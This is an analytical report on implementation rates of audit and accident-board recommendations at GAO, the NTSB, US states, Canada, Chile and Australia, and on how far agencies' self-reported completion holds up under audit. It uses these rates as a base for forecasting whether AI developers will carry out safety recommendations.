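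Between April and September 2025, TIGTA referred 283 investigations of employees to the IRS, which took action on 259 (92 percent) and closed the other 24 without action. The rate covers misconduct cases, not audit recommendations. A manager can discipline an employee with a single decision, while an audit recommendation may call for a new computer system. If anything, the figure suggests how high response rates can be when the request is narrow and one person can carry it out.

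#### Lists of what remains open

The lists that agencies must publish under the 2019 law on budget papers should help fill the gap. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 767 GAO and inspector general recommendations that had been open for more than a year on September 30, 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*. Another 26 came off the list during that fiscal year without being implemented, because HHS disagreed with them or they were no longer valid. Neither number includes recommendations that HHS completed, so they don't give a rate.

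Such lists are too inconsistent to add up reliably across the government. In 2023, GAO examined the lists that 24 large agencies had attached to their fiscal 2024 budgets. Twenty generally included the details GAO looked for, and 16 of those also submitted the lists properly. But one agency left out recommendations issued after January 2021, while another included some from as late as January 2023. Some agencies described the status of a recommendation only as "open" or "in progress". GAO asked the White House budget office to clarify what the lists should contain and which dates they should cover.

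The best available substitute for a cohort rate is GAO's figure for the same agencies, such as 88 percent at VA and 67 percent at the Defense Department. These figures may not apply to inspectors general, who often address narrower problems, such as stock levels in a hospital's supply room. An agency may fix those faster than the government-wide problems that GAO tends to study.

A rough calculation supports this. The VA inspector general averaged 3.3 recommendations for each report or other product (333 ÷ 102). If that were typical of all inspectors general, their 1,999 reports would have contained about 6,500 recommendations. The Congressional Research Service counts over 12,000 open ones, so the average time on the list would be:

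12,000 ÷ 6,500 = 1.8 years

The comparable figure for GAO was 2.7 years. VA may not be typical, and a recommendation can leave either list without anyone acting on it, so the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

### States, provinces and Chile

Rates vary far more outside the federal government. The table lists them beside GAO's, and one column marks the rates that cover only agreed recommendations. The figures for British Columbia, Connecticut, Manitoba and Chile are headline rates. Where terms are marked "unconfirmed", a forecaster should check them in the office's own follow-up report before relying on the number.

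| Audit office | Set counted | Time allowed | Who judged | Only agreed? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1,179 recommendations from five fiscal years | About 1 to 6 years | Auditors, partly from recipients' reports | Yes, including partly agreed | 94% |
| GAO, yearly batch | All recommendations from fiscal 2021 | 5 years | GAO staff | No | 78% |
| GAO, duplication reports | 2,148 recommendations since 2011, some to Congress | Up to 15 years | GAO staff | No | 72% |
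| British Columbia | 151 recommendations | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 66% |
| Chile | Audit observations | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About 50% |
| Connecticut | Recommendations to state agencies | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 42% |
| Manitoba | Recommendations after four years | 4 years | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 39% |

British Columbia's rate is about 100 completed recommendations out of 151. Chile's rate, unlike the others, is based on observations, which are problems that auditors found. An organization may be able to resolve a problem in a way that no one recommended.

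### How much of the spread is real

The rates in the table range from 39 to 94 percent, and differences in the time allowed could account for much of that spread. If GAO's rate is between 41 and 60 percent after two years, Connecticut's 42 percent and Chile's 50 percent would be ordinary for offices that check after about two years. British Columbia's 66 percent would be ordinary after about four. Until we know the time allowed, none of these three rates is good evidence of unusually poor follow-through.

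How partly completed recommendations are counted usually matters less. Giving credit for them raises the rate in GAO's duplication reports from 72 to 77 percent, and would add about five points in Colorado. The effect could be much larger where many recommendations are only partly complete, as in Colorado's cybersecurity audit.

Colorado and GAO are 16 points apart, and the records allow a partial correction. Counting the recommendations that Colorado's agencies refused, and restoring the 47 cybersecurity items that auditors later found unfinished, gives:

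(1,110 − 47) ÷ 1,200 = 89 percent

A gap of about 11 points remains between Colorado and GAO. Time doesn't explain it, since most of Colorado's recommendations were newer than GAO's and had less time to be carried out. Some of the gap may be real, because state auditors recommend many small fixes to accounting and record-keeping, while GAO often asks large departments to change how they run whole programs. Some may also come from agencies' self-reports that auditors haven't tested as thoroughly as those of the state's IT agency.

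Manitoba's low rate is harder to explain. Its 39 percent is a four-year rate, and GAO's four-year rates ran from 70 to 77 percent, so the length of follow-up can't account for the gap. The strict rule on partial completion can't either, because GAO already uses it. Refusals could lower Manitoba's rate if the office counts them, but organizations there would have had to accept only 52 of every 100 recommendations to have completed 75 percent of what they accepted (39 ÷ 0.75). That would be very unusual, given that Australian agencies accept more than 90 percent.

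The gap between Manitoba's rate and GAO's could still be due to a difference in counting. Some follow-up reports drop recommendations once they are complete, so their rates cover only those left open after earlier follow-ups, not the full set originally issued. If Manitoba's figure isn't calculated this way, much of the gap probably reflects a real difference in how many recommendations are carried out.

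GAO's rates for individual agencies are the strongest evidence of real differences, because GAO judges all the agencies by the same deadline and the same rule on partial work. The rates for VA and the Defense Department are still 21 points apart. The two agencies may differ in how hard they try, or GAO may ask the Defense Department for harder things. Either way, a forecaster who applied the government-wide rate of 77 percent to both would have been 11 points too low for VA and 10 points too high for the Defense Department.

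## Rates at accident investigation boards

The NTSB reported a success rate of about 82 percent for its recommendations in 1992, 2008 and 2025. But that figure doesn't track a fixed group of recommendations over time, and in the 2000s the board counted some as successes before anyone had carried them out.

### How the NTSB classifies replies

A new NTSB recommendation starts with the status "Open—Await Response". When the recipient replies, staff evaluate the letter and the board's members approve a status. Only a board vote can close a recommendation, according to NTSB. The last column of the table shows how the board counts each main status in its "acceptance rate".

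| Status | When the board uses it | In the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans an action that would comply once completed | Success |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans a different action that would meet the same aim | Success |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, offers an alternative the board rejects, or moves too slowly | Failure |
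| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the board asked | Success |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the aim in another way | Success |
| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient has done more than the board asked | Success |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and more letters would not help, or it has run out of time | Failure |
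| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the board that the action would not work, already complied, or was the wrong recipient | Left out |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation covers the same ground | Left out |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have removed the need for the action | Left out |

The board gives no credit for partial completion under any of these statuses. In 2012 it asked the Coast Guard to make its post-accident drug and alcohol testing of civilian staff follow federal marine rules. The Coast Guard later updated its policies and asked the board to close the recommendation, but board staff found that the new policies did not require alcohol tests for civilians. The board closed the recommendation as unacceptable in 2025, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

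In that case, staff checked the recipient's claim against its documents. For an acceptable closure, the board requires only that the recipient's response "indicates" that the work is complete, so other closures may depend on weaker evidence. The NTSB's standard is therefore probably less demanding than GAO's, which requires staff to verify and document each action.

### What the acceptance rate counts

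The board's figures for the FAA from the late 2000s show how it calculated the rate. By then the FAA had received 4,429 recommendations.

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed, action completed | 3,090 |
| Closed, unacceptable | 659 |
| Closed for other reasons | 241 |
| Open, acceptable plan | 264 |
| Open, unacceptable response | 94 |
| Open, no reply yet | 81 |

The board gave the FAA's acceptance rate as 81.67 percent. The following calculation reproduces it, and the same formula works for the other transport agencies:

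(3,090 + 264) ÷ (3,090 + 264 + 659 + 94) = 3,354 ÷ 4,107 = 81.67 percent

The numerator includes 264 recommendations that the FAA had only promised to carry out. They make little difference to the FAA's rate, which would be 82.4 percent if only closed recommendations were counted. Such promises matter more for a young agency. They made up 24 of the 49 successes at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses.

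The 241 recommendations that the board closed for other reasons have a larger effect on the FAA's figure. If they are counted, the FAA completed 77 percent of its closed recommendations (3,090 ÷ 3,990). It completed 70 percent of all the recommendations the board had ever sent it (3,090 ÷ 4,429).

Readers can easily mistake the acceptance rate for an implementation rate. AIN's *NTSB* (2007), an aviation news item, reported that recipients had implemented 82 percent of the more than 12,100 recommendations issued since 1967. But 989 were still open at the time. For the statement to be true, recipients would have had to complete about 89 percent of the closed ones:

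(0.82 × 12,100) ÷ (12,100 − 989) = 9,922 ÷ 11,111 = 89 percent

The board's wording no longer counts plans. Its 2025 report states that recipients have implemented 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That figure may still exclude recommendations closed for other reasons. In the late 2000s, agencies in the Department of Transportation had completed 82 percent of their closed recommendations excluding those cases, and 75 percent including them.

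### Why the cumulative rate barely moved

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports an acceptance rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent in every year from 1988 to 2008. Each figure covers every recommendation since 1967, so one year's results have little effect on it, and the steady rate doesn't show that recipients behaved the same way throughout. By January 2009 the board had issued 12,916 recommendations, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Issued by Mode* (2009).

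In 2001 the rate fell from 82.4 to 82.0 percent, which looks trivial. Suppose that the board had already judged 10,000 recommendations as successes or failures, and that it judged another 400 that year. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. The share of successes among the new 400 would then have been:

(0.820 × 10,400 − 0.824 × 10,000) ÷ 400 = 288 ÷ 400 = 72 percent

A fall of 0.4 points in the cumulative rate could therefore mean that recipients did about 10 points worse than usual that year. Even if all 400 recommendations had been failures, the cumulative rate would still have been 79 percent. The actual change is harder to interpret because the board can also reclassify old recommendations. For example, a plan that counted as a success in 1999 becomes a failure if the recipient abandons it in 2001.

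### The 2025 figures

The board issued 131 recommendations in 2025, closed 67 acceptably and closed 9 unacceptably, according to the statistics page that NTSB updated in August 2026. The acceptable share of closures was:

67 ÷ (67 + 9) = 88 percent

The annual report for the same year also gives 131 recommendations issued, but it counts 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, so the acceptable share is 90 percent (113 ÷ 125). The share is similar in both publications, but the number of completed recommendations differs, and neither publication explains why. Both counts are below the board's average of 188 acceptable closures a year from 2021 through 2025.

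Dividing the closures by the 131 recommendations issued would not give a meaningful rate, because most of the closures probably involved recommendations from earlier years. The board also counts a recommendation to ten railroads as one when issuing it but can count it as ten when closing it. Counted by recipient, the board issued 302 recommendations in 2025.

The 88 percent leaves out recommendations that are still open, so it isn't a cohort rate either. Suppose that two years after issuing 100 recommendations, the board has closed 30 as completed and two as refused, and 68 are still open. The acceptable share of closures is 94 percent (30 ÷ 32), but the cohort rate is 30 percent (30 ÷ 100).

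Recommendations that are refused, in particular, tend to stay open, because the board keeps trying to change the recipient's mind. In 2025, the board closed five recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, all acceptably. That is a rate of 100%, but it leaves out the agency's 62 open recommendations for which the board considered its response unacceptable.

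### Regulators and everyone else

The annual report lists 2025 closures for each agency in the Department of Transportation and for the Coast Guard. Subtracting these from the total gives a figure for everyone else, including manufacturers, airlines, railroads, trade associations, state governments and other public bodies.

| Recipient | Closed acceptably | Closed unacceptably | Acceptable share | Open with an unacceptable response |
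|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Other transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 27 | 1 | 96% | 137 |
| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not listed |

Regulators had a lower acceptable share than private recipients, entirely because of the FAA. Together, the agencies in the first two rows had an acceptable share of 84 percent (36 ÷ 43), 10 points below everyone else. Three of the FAA's six unacceptable closures came from one dispute over how it oversees air tours and other commercial flights that operate under its general rules, so the six are not independent cases.

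The FAA's longer record is better than its 2025 figure. In the late 2000s its acceptance rate was 82 percent, about average among regulators that had received more than 300 recommendations. Rates in that group ranged from 73 percent at the Coast Guard to 89 percent at the federal highway and car safety agencies.

Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, in *Up in the Air*, examined the board's aviation recommendations since 2000. Of 1,396 addressed to the FAA, the board had closed nearly 25 percent as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash, and 187 were still open. That allows a rough ceiling on the share completed:

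(1,396 − 349 − 187) ÷ 1,396 = 860 ÷ 1,396 = 62 percent

The true share is probably a little lower, because the 860 include recommendations that the board withdrew or that later events made unnecessary. GAO's comparable figure is 78 percent after five years. The FAA had up to 25 years to act on the oldest of these recommendations but had only just received the newest.

The choice of measure matters even more for railroads. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism center's count that the Federal Railroad Administration has acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations, or 6 percent. But the NTSB closed five recommendations to the agency in 2025, all acceptably, and the agency's acceptance rate was 76 percent in the late 2000s. If the 81 are mostly recommendations that were already open, the 6 percent leaves out those already closed, as any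 rate based on open recommendations does.

#### Different requests

Companies and trade associations often receive easier requests than regulators do. After a 2023 fire on a dinner cruise ship in Boston Harbor, the board made a recommendation to the Passenger Vessel Association, which responded by telling its members about the fire and its lessons. De Havilland Canada, the seaplane manufacturer, received three recommendations. It met one by sending operators a message about unapproved seals and the other two by revising a manual.

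The board often asks a regulator to write a rule for a whole industry. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that any rule the agency proposes must go to the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis. The NTSB doesn't have to submit one when it makes a recommendation. The journalists looked at letters about recommendations where the board found the FAA's response unacceptable, and found the word "cost" in 90 cases and references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29.

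A rule can also cover too little to satisfy the board. In 2006 a regional jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The board sent the FAA 11 recommendations, and the agency carried out most of them. In one that it did not fully carry out, the board asked for cockpit equipment that would warn pilots when they lined up on the wrong runway. The FAA made changes for commercial airlines but not for other flights that carry paying passengers, and the board closed the recommendation, rating the FAA's response unacceptable.

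Regulators sometimes refuse small requests. In 2021 the board asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about an accident and to stress existing guidance on airlines going through mergers, high staff turnover or similar upheaval. The FAA answered that it had already told all its employees about the accident in a daily bulletin, and it considered its work complete. The bulletin predated the recommendation and did not mention the guidance. The board closed the recommendation in 2025 and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable.

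The 94 percent rate for everyone else is therefore weak evidence that private companies are more willing to act. It probably also overstates the share of recommendations they complete, because the annual report lists open, unacceptable responses only for the transport agencies and the Coast Guard, so a company that has stalled for years does not appear in the table. Still, an AI developer that agrees to log changes to its safety settings is more like De Havilland than the FAA, because it can make the change itself without writing a rule for anyone else.

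### How long closure takes

The NTSB's statement that closure usually takes several years fits the individual cases. In July 2019 the board announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its list of most wanted safety improvements (NTSB (2019)). Each recommendation's number includes its year of issue, which gives its approximate age. The six that recipients had completed were about 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 10 years old, with a median of three and a half. The one the board closed as unacceptable was about seven. The most wanted list favors important and difficult changes, so ordinary recommendations may close faster.

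The three De Havilland recommendations took about three years, even though they required only new instructions and a message. Refused recommendations take longer to close. Seven that were addressed to the transport agencies and the Coast Guard were about 4 to 13 years old when the board closed them in 2025.

The same rough method used for GAO's list gives an average for the FAA. The board sent the agency about 56 recommendations a year from 2000 (1,396 ÷ 25), and 187 were open at the end:

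187 ÷ 56 = 3.3 years

The FAA had 439 open recommendations in the late 2000s and has fewer now, so its average over the whole period was probably longer than 3.3 years. Even 3.3 years is longer than GAO's average of 2.7.

These times run until the board votes, which may be months after the recipient finished the work. That delay affects a forecast of verified completion. On this evidence, fewer than half of the board's recommendations probably reach an acceptable closure within 24 months. Urgent recommendations are probably the exception, because the board reserves them for imminent dangers and typically expects recipients to carry them out within a year.

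### Boards for chemical plants and other countries

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at industrial plants. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, and it sends many of its recommendations to the companies that run the plants. Its record is therefore a closer match for AI developers than GAO's.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board rates replies to its recommendations on a scale from unsatisfactory to fully satisfactory, with steps between for good intentions and partial action. A Canadian rate that counted only the top grade would be stricter than the NTSB's old acceptance rate, which gave full credit for a plan. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch sends most of its recommendations through the rail regulator, which must ensure that companies consider them and must report back on what the companies did. Unlike most AI developers, these private companies answer to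 a regulator with legal power over them.

Because of these differences, the NTSB's 82 percent can't stand in for the rate at any of the three.

### After the collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The aftermath shows how quickly recipients of safety recommendations act when public attention is greatest.

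In March 2025 the board issued two urgent recommendations, asking the FAA to close a stretch of a helicopter route when planes were using certain runways and to find an alternative. The FAA had already restricted helicopters in the area in January. FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* states that the agency addressed both recommendations immediately, and the board agrees that the government acted at once. A formal rule took until January 2026, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Before the crash, a working group on helicopter traffic at the airport had recommended moving or removing the same route, but the FAA had not done so.

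The NTSB adopted its final report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, on January 27, 2026. It contains 50 new recommendations: 33 for the FAA, eight for the Army, five for a military aviation policy board, two for the Department of Transportation, one for the department's inspector general and one for RTCA, a standards body. On February 17 the board sent letters asking for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026).

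The FAA's replies appeared on May 18, the last day of that period. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that the agency had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. In many of the replies, the FAA promised only to review or evaluate something. The Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations it received, or at least with their intent.

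The FAA's plan can serve as a rough forecast. More than half of 33 means at least 17, and the end of 2027 is 23 months after the final report:

17 ÷ 33 = 52 percent

That is close to the middle estimate of 50 percent for GAO's recommendations after 24 months. The FAA's figure is a plan, though, and the board may not accept everything the agency considers finished. But the FAA said "more than half", so it may mean more than 17.

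Six months after the final report, Homendy (2026) wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". The statement gives no count of completed recommendations. Homendy praised Congress for taking "significant, historic steps" but noted that lawmakers had left for their August break without passing a final bill.

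In September the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its safety recommendations unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). If the FAA never changes its position on those 11, it can complete at most 67 percent of the recommendations. But an unacceptable reply isn't always a refusal, and the FAA may still satisfy the board on some of the 11.

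#### Equipment the board has sought since 2008

The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. Homendy told Shepardson that it could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. Since 2008, the board has pressed the FAA to require it.

The FAA's earlier replies show that it can agree with the aim of a recommendation without carrying it out. After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska, the board recommended ADS-B traffic warning systems for charter and commuter flights. The FAA agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety" but preferred to encourage operators to install them voluntarily. When the board objected in 2022, the agency took almost a year and a half to reply that it would not add any requirements, according to The Air Current.

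In May 2026 the FAA wrote that it would start work on a rule, but that Congress might affect the timing and approach. Its administrator said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. By September the board was complaining that the FAA had not said whether it intended to require the equipment.

Congress has also moved slowly, despite wide support. The Senate passed its bill unanimously in December 2025, but a fast-track vote in the House fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. The House passed its own version in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. In November lawmakers agreed to require the equipment on airliners and other civilian aircraft, according to the Associated Press's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk* (2026). Four committees reached a final agreement on the legislation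 on December 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), but more than 22 months after the collision, Congress had still not enacted it.

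## How far self-reported completion can be trusted

GAO and the NTSB decide for themselves whether a recipient has carried out a recommendation, but for many other recommendations, the only evidence of completion is the recipient's own report.

Since 2019, the Australian National Audit Office has repeatedly audited whether federal agencies carried out the recommendations they had accepted. In the first six of these audits, it checked 72 of its own recommendations that agencies had reported as implemented. Agencies had fully implemented 42 of them, or 58 percent.

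### How the auditors check

The seventh audit, published in 2024, covered the National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA), which leads federal policy for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and Indigenous Business Australia, which supports Indigenous businesses. The auditors selected 31 of 71 recommendations from parliamentary committees and ANAO itself. They considered only those the government or agency had agreed to, and excluded any made after December 2022 to give agencies time to act. They also avoided recommendations that largely repeated others. They kept six for a separate audit and checked the other 25.

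The auditors read the agencies' files, met their staff and gave each recommendation one of five grades.

| Grade | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Implemented | Evidence that the agency took the agreed action and met the recommendation's intent |
| Largely implemented | Action that fell short of the intent, or that the agency did not complete |
| Partly implemented | Action that fell well short of the intent, or only the first steps |
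| Not implemented | No evidence of the agreed action, or action that missed the intent |
| Ongoing | Evidence of continuing work that the agency itself regards as unfinished |

The distinction between "short" and "well short" is a matter of judgment, so the count of fully implemented recommendations is more reliable than the split between the next two grades.

This kind of checking is expensive. The audit cost about A$450,000, or A$18,000 for each of the 25 recommendations, although some of the money went to reviewing how the agencies manage recommendations in general.

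### Results of the seven audits

The total row adds the seven results together and is not an official figure.

| Published | Agencies | Checked | Fully done | Largely | Partly | Not done | Ongoing | Share fully done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Four in agriculture and infrastructure | 23 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 26% |
| June 2020 | Four in education and health | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
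| April 2021 | Defence | 32 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 47% |
| May 2022 | Home Affairs | 25 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 64% |
| May 2023 | Three in the Attorney-General's portfolio | 27 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 26% |
| February 2024 | Finance | 18 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 44% |
| 2024 | Two in Indigenous affairs | 25 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 36% |
| Total | | 183 | 94 | 17 | 34 | 16 | 22 | 51% |

Agencies had fully implemented 94 of the 183 recommendations (51 percent), and fully or largely implemented 111 (61 percent). But rates in individual audits ranged from 26 to 100 percent, so the pooled rate is a poor guide to any one organization.

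The perfect score in June 2020 raises the total considerably. Without that audit, the share fully implemented falls to 41 percent (61 ÷ 150), and the share fully or largely implemented to 52 percent (78 ÷ 150). That score calls for some caution because ANAO worded its conclusion negatively, stating that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the agencies had not implemented the recommendations. Auditors often use such wording when they have tested less evidence than in a full audit. But the agencies had had at least three years to act on the parliamentary recommendations in that sample, and they may have done the work.

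The auditors also chose which agencies and recommendations to examine instead of drawing a random sample, so the pooled rate may be wrong for government as a whole. It is too low if they favored agencies with known problems. It could also be too high, because an agency that knows auditors are coming has a reason to finish old work.

The auditors also changed the grades they used. In 2019 they did not use "largely implemented", and they graded three recommendations "not fully implemented", which the table counts as partly done. In a later audit, they might have graded some of those "largely implemented".

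Parliamentary committees made many of the 183 recommendations, and agencies tend to track those less carefully than audit office recommendations. In the three audits that report the two types separately (Defence, Finance and Indigenous affairs), agencies had fully or largely implemented 26 of 41 audit office recommendations (63 percent) but only 15 of 34 parliamentary ones (44 percent). An outside reviewer's finding at an AI developer is more like an audit office recommendation, so 61 percent may be slightly low as a comparison.

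Finally, 22 recommendations were still under way. Excluding them would raise the share fully implemented to 58 percent (94 ÷ 161), but including them makes more sense for a forecast with a deadline, because unfinished work counts as a miss.

#### The 2025 follow-up

The six recommendations the auditors had kept for a separate audit concerned targets for Indigenous employment and suppliers in large government contracts. Agencies accepted all six in 2020 and had closed them by July 2021. According to ANAO's *Targets for Minimum Indigenous Employment or Supply Use* (2025), none had been fully implemented almost five years after the agencies accepted them.

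Three of the six recommendations applied to NIAA alone. The auditors graded two of these largely implemented and one not implemented. Each of the other three applied to six agencies, so the auditors gave 18 more grades, of which seven were "largely implemented" and 11 were "partly implemented".

Adding these six recommendations to the pool would lower the share fully implemented from 51 to 50 percent (94 ÷ 189). But this would count some work twice, because the auditors had already graded the Home Affairs department on three of the six in 2022.

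One of those three recommendations asked agencies to check whether contractors were meeting the targets. The auditors judged in 2022 that Home Affairs had fully implemented it, but in 2025 that it had done so only in part. The department's practice may have slipped, or the auditors may have tested more. In 2025 an agency earned the top grade only if it had written proper guidance and its contracts also complied in practice. Even a verified finding of completion therefore depends on what the auditors tested, and it can go out of date.

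### What agencies claimed

In 2024, auditors checked 11 audit office recommendations at NIAA. The agency considered all of them fully implemented. The auditors agreed on four, and graded one largely implemented and six partly implemented.

The table compares claims of completion with what auditors later found. The 72 earlier claims probably include Defence's 14. The last row compares Colorado's statewide report with the later follow-up on its IT agency.

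| Organization | Reported as done | Fully done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous Business Australia | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Agencies in the six earlier Australian audits | 72 | 42 | 58% |
| Australian Department of Defence | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| NIAA | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Colorado's IT agency | 63 | 16 | 25% |

In most of the Australian cases where a claim of completion failed, the agency had taken some action. Of the 72 earlier claims, auditors graded 11 as largely implemented, 14 as partly implemented and five as not implemented. An agency that reports completion has usually acted, but it has often stopped early or done something narrower than the auditors asked for.

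Agencies may be more reliable when they report unfinished work. NIAA described seven of its ten parliamentary recommendations as ongoing and one as partly implemented, and the auditors agreed with all eight descriptions. They also agreed that the agency had implemented the other two. A forecaster can reasonably accept reports of unfinished work and check only claims of completion.

Early claims of completion deserve particular care. NIAA closed its 11 audit recommendations three to 11 months after agreeing to them, so its self-reported completion rate at 12 months would have been 100 percent. When auditors checked in August 2024, the recommendations were two and a half to four and a half years old, and the verified completion rate was 36 percent.

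### How organizations close unfinished work

Some false closures happen when an agency writes a policy but does not apply it. In 2020 ANAO recommended that NIAA implement a strategy for measuring whether the contract targets helped Indigenous workers and businesses. NIAA wrote a strategy and closed the recommendation in March 2021, but ANAO found that the agency never implemented it.

The same thing happened with a risk management plan for a housing program in the Northern Territory. NIAA wrote the plan, which called for monthly reviews, but skipped them in most months. In June 2023 the agency told its audit committee that it might previously have closed a recommendation once it had developed a new policy, but that it would now need evidence of how the policy worked in practice before closing one.

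An AI developer could make the same mistake by requiring engineers to log every change to its safety settings, then reporting the recommendation as complete without checking that they log the changes.

Agencies also close recommendations before the work is done because they expect to finish it. In July 2020, NIAA closed a recommendation to make contract reporting more complete. By its own figures, the active reporting rate was then 49 percent, and it had not yet made the planned upgrades to the reporting system. The upgrades and other measures later helped, and the auditors graded the recommendation largely implemented, but NIAA did much of the work after it had stopped tracking the recommendation as unfinished.

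A recommendation that calls for ongoing work is easy to close too soon. ANAO had asked NIAA to publish certain employment and procurement results every year. The agency published them once, in August 2020, and closed the recommendation that November. Someone who checked that month would have found a recent publication and no missed deadline. Only a later check could show that the agency had stopped. A recommendation to keep a permanent log can be closed too soon in the same way.

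In another case, NIAA counted a recommendation as implemented after effectively abandoning it. The auditors had asked the agency to revise the plan for the housing program so that the public could see how each government would meet its goals. NIAA discussed changes with the Northern Territory's government but never made them, and wrote in its closure report that amending the plan "would not be practical" at that stage.

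#### The Defence cases

The Department of Defence considered all 14 audit office recommendations in the sample implemented, but the auditors found that seven were. The department also counted 12 of 18 parliamentary recommendations as implemented, while the auditors counted eight.

Some of the gap arose because Defence counted replying to a recommendation as implementing it. The auditors rated five of the parliamentary recommendations as not implemented. For three of these, Defence thought the government's written response to Parliament was all that was required, although each recommendation clearly called for more. Defence had decided not to carry out the other two and had not told the committees that made them.

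In other cases the department formally accepted a recommendation but disagreed with its substance. Defence keeps lists of troubled military projects, known as Projects of Concern and Projects of Interest. ANAO recommended a consistent method for deciding when a project should join or leave the lists, and Defence agreed. When ANAO returned, it found no clear criteria. Defence said it had met the recommendation's intent, but also that designing hard criteria for entry "would be absurd". ANAO concluded that Defence was in effect disagreeing with a recommendation it had told Parliament it accepted.

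A reader can sometimes see the problem in advance, as in an earlier reply from Defence about the navy's Anzac frigates. The auditors asked Defence to write guidance on when a proposal to start or change a maintenance program should go to senior decision makers. Defence agreed "with qualification", but wrote that its manual already contained considerable guidance and that other documents were a better place for any changes. Another department issues some of those documents. In that reply, Defence did not commit to filling the gap in its own guidance.

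#### Who approves the closure

Weak internal checks let such closures through. NIAA staff prepared a closure report for each of the 11 audit recommendations. One report had no supporting evidence, and the agency's audit committee received only one of the 11 reports. The committee accepted all the closures anyway, and its minutes recorded how many recommendations were closed but not which ones.

Indigenous Business Australia had similar habits until September 2022, when its audit committee asked to see evidence. By then staff had marked six parts of the agency's recommendations as completed. They rechecked all six, found too little evidence for one and reopened it. The agency's record in the 2024 audit was much better than NIAA's, but four recommendations are too few to show that the committee's request was the reason.

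Work is sometimes complete even when the evidence for it is poor. Defence officials closed eight of the 14 audit recommendations on insufficient evidence, according to ANAO. But the auditors judged only seven of the 14 less than fully implemented, so Defence must have completed at least one of the eight. The auditors learned this by asking the staff who did the work for more detail, and a reviewer with less access might have marked that recommendation as incomplete.

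The finance department, which oversees rules for the whole government, had the same weakness. ANAO's *Implementation of Parliamentary Committee and Auditor-General Recommendations* reports that the department had closed four recommendations as implemented without adequate evidence.

### How much to discount a self-report

Each year the audit office asks agencies which of its recommendations they implemented within 24 months. Agencies reported completing 80 percent of the 739 recommendations made between mid-2017 and mid-2022, with yearly rates between 77 and 84 percent.

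ANAO summarizes its findings in two round numbers. Agencies report that they implement over 75 percent of recommendations within 24 months, and about a quarter of the recommendations they describe as implemented turn out to be partly implemented or not implemented at all. Together these suggest a corrected rate of about:

0.75 × 0.75 = 56 percent

This is close to the pooled rate of 61 percent from the seven audits. Both figures count largely implemented recommendations as successes. The "quarter" includes only the 19 of 72 claims that received the two lowest grades. Another 11 also fell short, but by less.

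The forecast for AI developers gives no credit for partly finished work, so it needs the stricter count. Using the average self-reported rate and the share of claims that proved fully true gives:

0.80 × (42 ÷ 72) = 47 percent

The matching pooled rate is 51 percent. The two results are not independent, because the 72 claims come from the same series of audits. They also cover different mixes of recommendations and different lengths of time, so some of the agreement may be due to chance.

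A further correction is needed because the survey appears to include recommendations that agencies refused. Its count for 2020–21 is 165, the office's total for that year, of which agencies accepted 152. They reported implementing 77 percent of the 165, or about 127. If none of the refused recommendations were among them, the self-reported rate for agreed recommendations was 84 percent (127 ÷ 152). Applying the same discount gives:

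0.84 × (42 ÷ 72) = 49 percent

That is close to the estimate of 53 percent for accepted GAO recommendations after 24 months, which comes from different evidence. The Australian figure could be too high because auditors often checked long after the agency claimed completion and may have credited work finished in between. It could be too low if auditors tended to examine the most doubtful claims.

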